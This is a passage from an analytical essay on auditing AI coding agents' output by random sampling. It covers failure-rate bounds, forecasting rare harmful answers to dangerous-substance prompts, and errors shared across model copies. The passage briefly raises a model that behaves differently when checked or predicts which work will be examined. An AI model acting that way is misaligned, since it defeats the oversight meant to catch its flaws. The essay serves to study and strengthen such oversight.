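| Flaw that exposes customer data | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Flaw that could cause a disaster | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

At ten minutes each, three million checks would take 500,000 hours, or nearly 280 people working for a year. Even if someone carefully checked all 196,212 pull requests in He and colleagues' study and found no failures, the result would only support an upper limit of about 1 in 65,000 on the failure rate for future work of the same kind.

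Converting everything to money doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose a data leak would cost $10 million. After 300 clean checks, the upper bound on how often changes cause a leak is 1 percent, so the upper bound on the expected loss is $100,000 per merged change. That is far too high to be useful, although 300 clean checks would be more than enough for misleading comments.

The checker may want to know only about this month's changes. If one of the month's 20,000 changes contains a serious flaw, a random sample of 300 has a 1.5 percent chance of including it. To have a 95 percent chance, she would have to examine 19,000 changes.

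She therefore can't rely on a random sample to catch the worst errors. Auditors examine every item larger than the sampling interval, and a company can similarly require a full review of every change that affects customer data or payments. Restricting what the rest of the code can access would keep the number of these changes small. The company may misjudge which changes are dangerous, so she should still sample the others at random to see whether any needed a full review.

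### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to get more information from each test by estimating the probability that a prompt would produce a bad answer. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and an ordinary test records only whether one answer was bad. A prompt with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a bad answer will usually pass a single test, even though it is more worrying than a prompt with a 1 in a billion chance.

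They ranked the prompts by this probability and studied how the highest values grow as the number of prompts increases. Let Q(*n*) be the probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. In their model

−log Q(*n*) = C × *n*^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies the logarithm of the probability by the same fraction.

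Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The one-in-100 prompt has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a bad answer, and the one-in-1,000 prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance. In base 10 the logarithms are −6 and −4, so the fraction is two thirds, and the developer can extend the series:

| Prompt | Logarithm | Chance of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | −6.00 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| One in 1,000 | −4.00 | 0.01% (measured) |
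| One in 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| One in 100,000 | −1.78 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| One in 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 6.5% (forecast) |

The developer would probably see no bad answers in the test, but should expect some among a million users' prompts.

Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, as were 72 percent across a wider range of test sizes. The method underestimated the highest risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe system.

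Accuracy to within a factor of ten is good for an event that nobody has yet observed, but poor for a company trying to enforce a limit of one in a million. The researchers also extrapolated to at most a thousand times as many prompts, whereas going from a test of 1,000 prompts to a billion would be a millionfold increase, twice as far on a logarithmic scale. They assumed the prompts in use would resemble those in the test, but attackers adapt their prompts.

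The experiments didn't include long coding tasks, where the method would be harder to apply. Most of the tests used the model's probability of producing a particular sentence or keyword, which takes one quick calculation. A flaw in a program can take many different forms, so a checker would probably have to run each task many times and examine every result.

### Errors shared by every copy

A company that runs 500 copies of one model may get the same mistake from all of them, whereas 500 human programmers make somewhat different mistakes.

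A shared mistake helps the checker if it is frequent. Wu and colleagues gave one model, Qwen2.5-32B, 90 tasks in a simulation library it knew imperfectly. Of its 18 programs for control devices, 17 failed because they used names that don't exist in the library. A random sample of ten of the 90 programs would have included at least one of these failures 89 percent of the time. After one change to the model's instructions, which gave the correct names priority, all 18 programs ran.

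Now suppose only one request in 10,000 involves a control device. A sample of 300 would have a 3 percent chance of including one, and the company would probably conclude that the model was sound. If a new customer then sent thousands of such requests, nearly all of them would fail. The sample's estimate, though correct for the old requests, would not apply to these.

A checker can reduce this risk by listing the kinds of task the company might receive and testing some of each, even those that are rare now, but she will miss any kind she didn't think of. An AI reviewer based on the same model may not help much, since it could treat the same non-existent names as real. Drawing the sample only after the work is finished offers some protection against a model that behaves differently when checked, though not if the model can predict which work people will examine.

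### The case for and against sampling agents' work

Agents are easier to examine than bookkeepers in several ways. A checker can repeat a task as often as she likes, and if the agent fails it 10 percent of the time, 20 runs have an 88 percent chance of revealing at least one failure. Those runs are still evidence about only one task. The agent's log can contain every command it ran. Agents also don't get tired, so the checker has less reason to worry that work done late on a Friday is worse than the rest.

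Sampling could also make better use of reviewers' time. Suppose a company merges 20,000 changes a month and, like the one He and colleagues studied, has people approve half of them without comment. If each approval takes three minutes, they spend 500 hours a month on it. In the same time, they could do 1,000 half-hour checks of randomly chosen changes. If they found no defects, the company could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.3 percent of its changes had a defect its reviewers could recognise. The silent approvals may stop a few obvious mistakes, but they don't let the company estimate its defect rate.

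The strongest objection to sampling is that it leaves defects in the changes nobody examined. If the 1,000 checks find ten defects, there are probably about 190 more in the other 19,000 changes, all already in use. The company can look for similar mistakes, correct the agent's instructions or stop merging its work, but it has to decide in advance what result would make it do so.

Reviewers may also become worse at recognising defects as agents do more of the work. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well. They also quote an OpenAI researcher who wrote that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore". The risk that reviewers miss defects in the work they check is a non-sampling risk, so a larger sample can't reduce it. The interviews that Bodkin and colleagues propose would address this risk directly,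 and a company could measure it more cheaply by planting known defects and counting how many its reviewers find.

Finally, coding agents' work changes faster than a company's accounts do. Three major models came out between September 2025 and February 2026, during the period He and colleagues studied, and a sample of one model's work is weak evidence about the next. A checker who examines 300 changes a month and has to start again every two and a half months can sample at most 750 changes each time. Even if she finds no defects, her upper bound on the defect rate can't fall below 0.4 percent.
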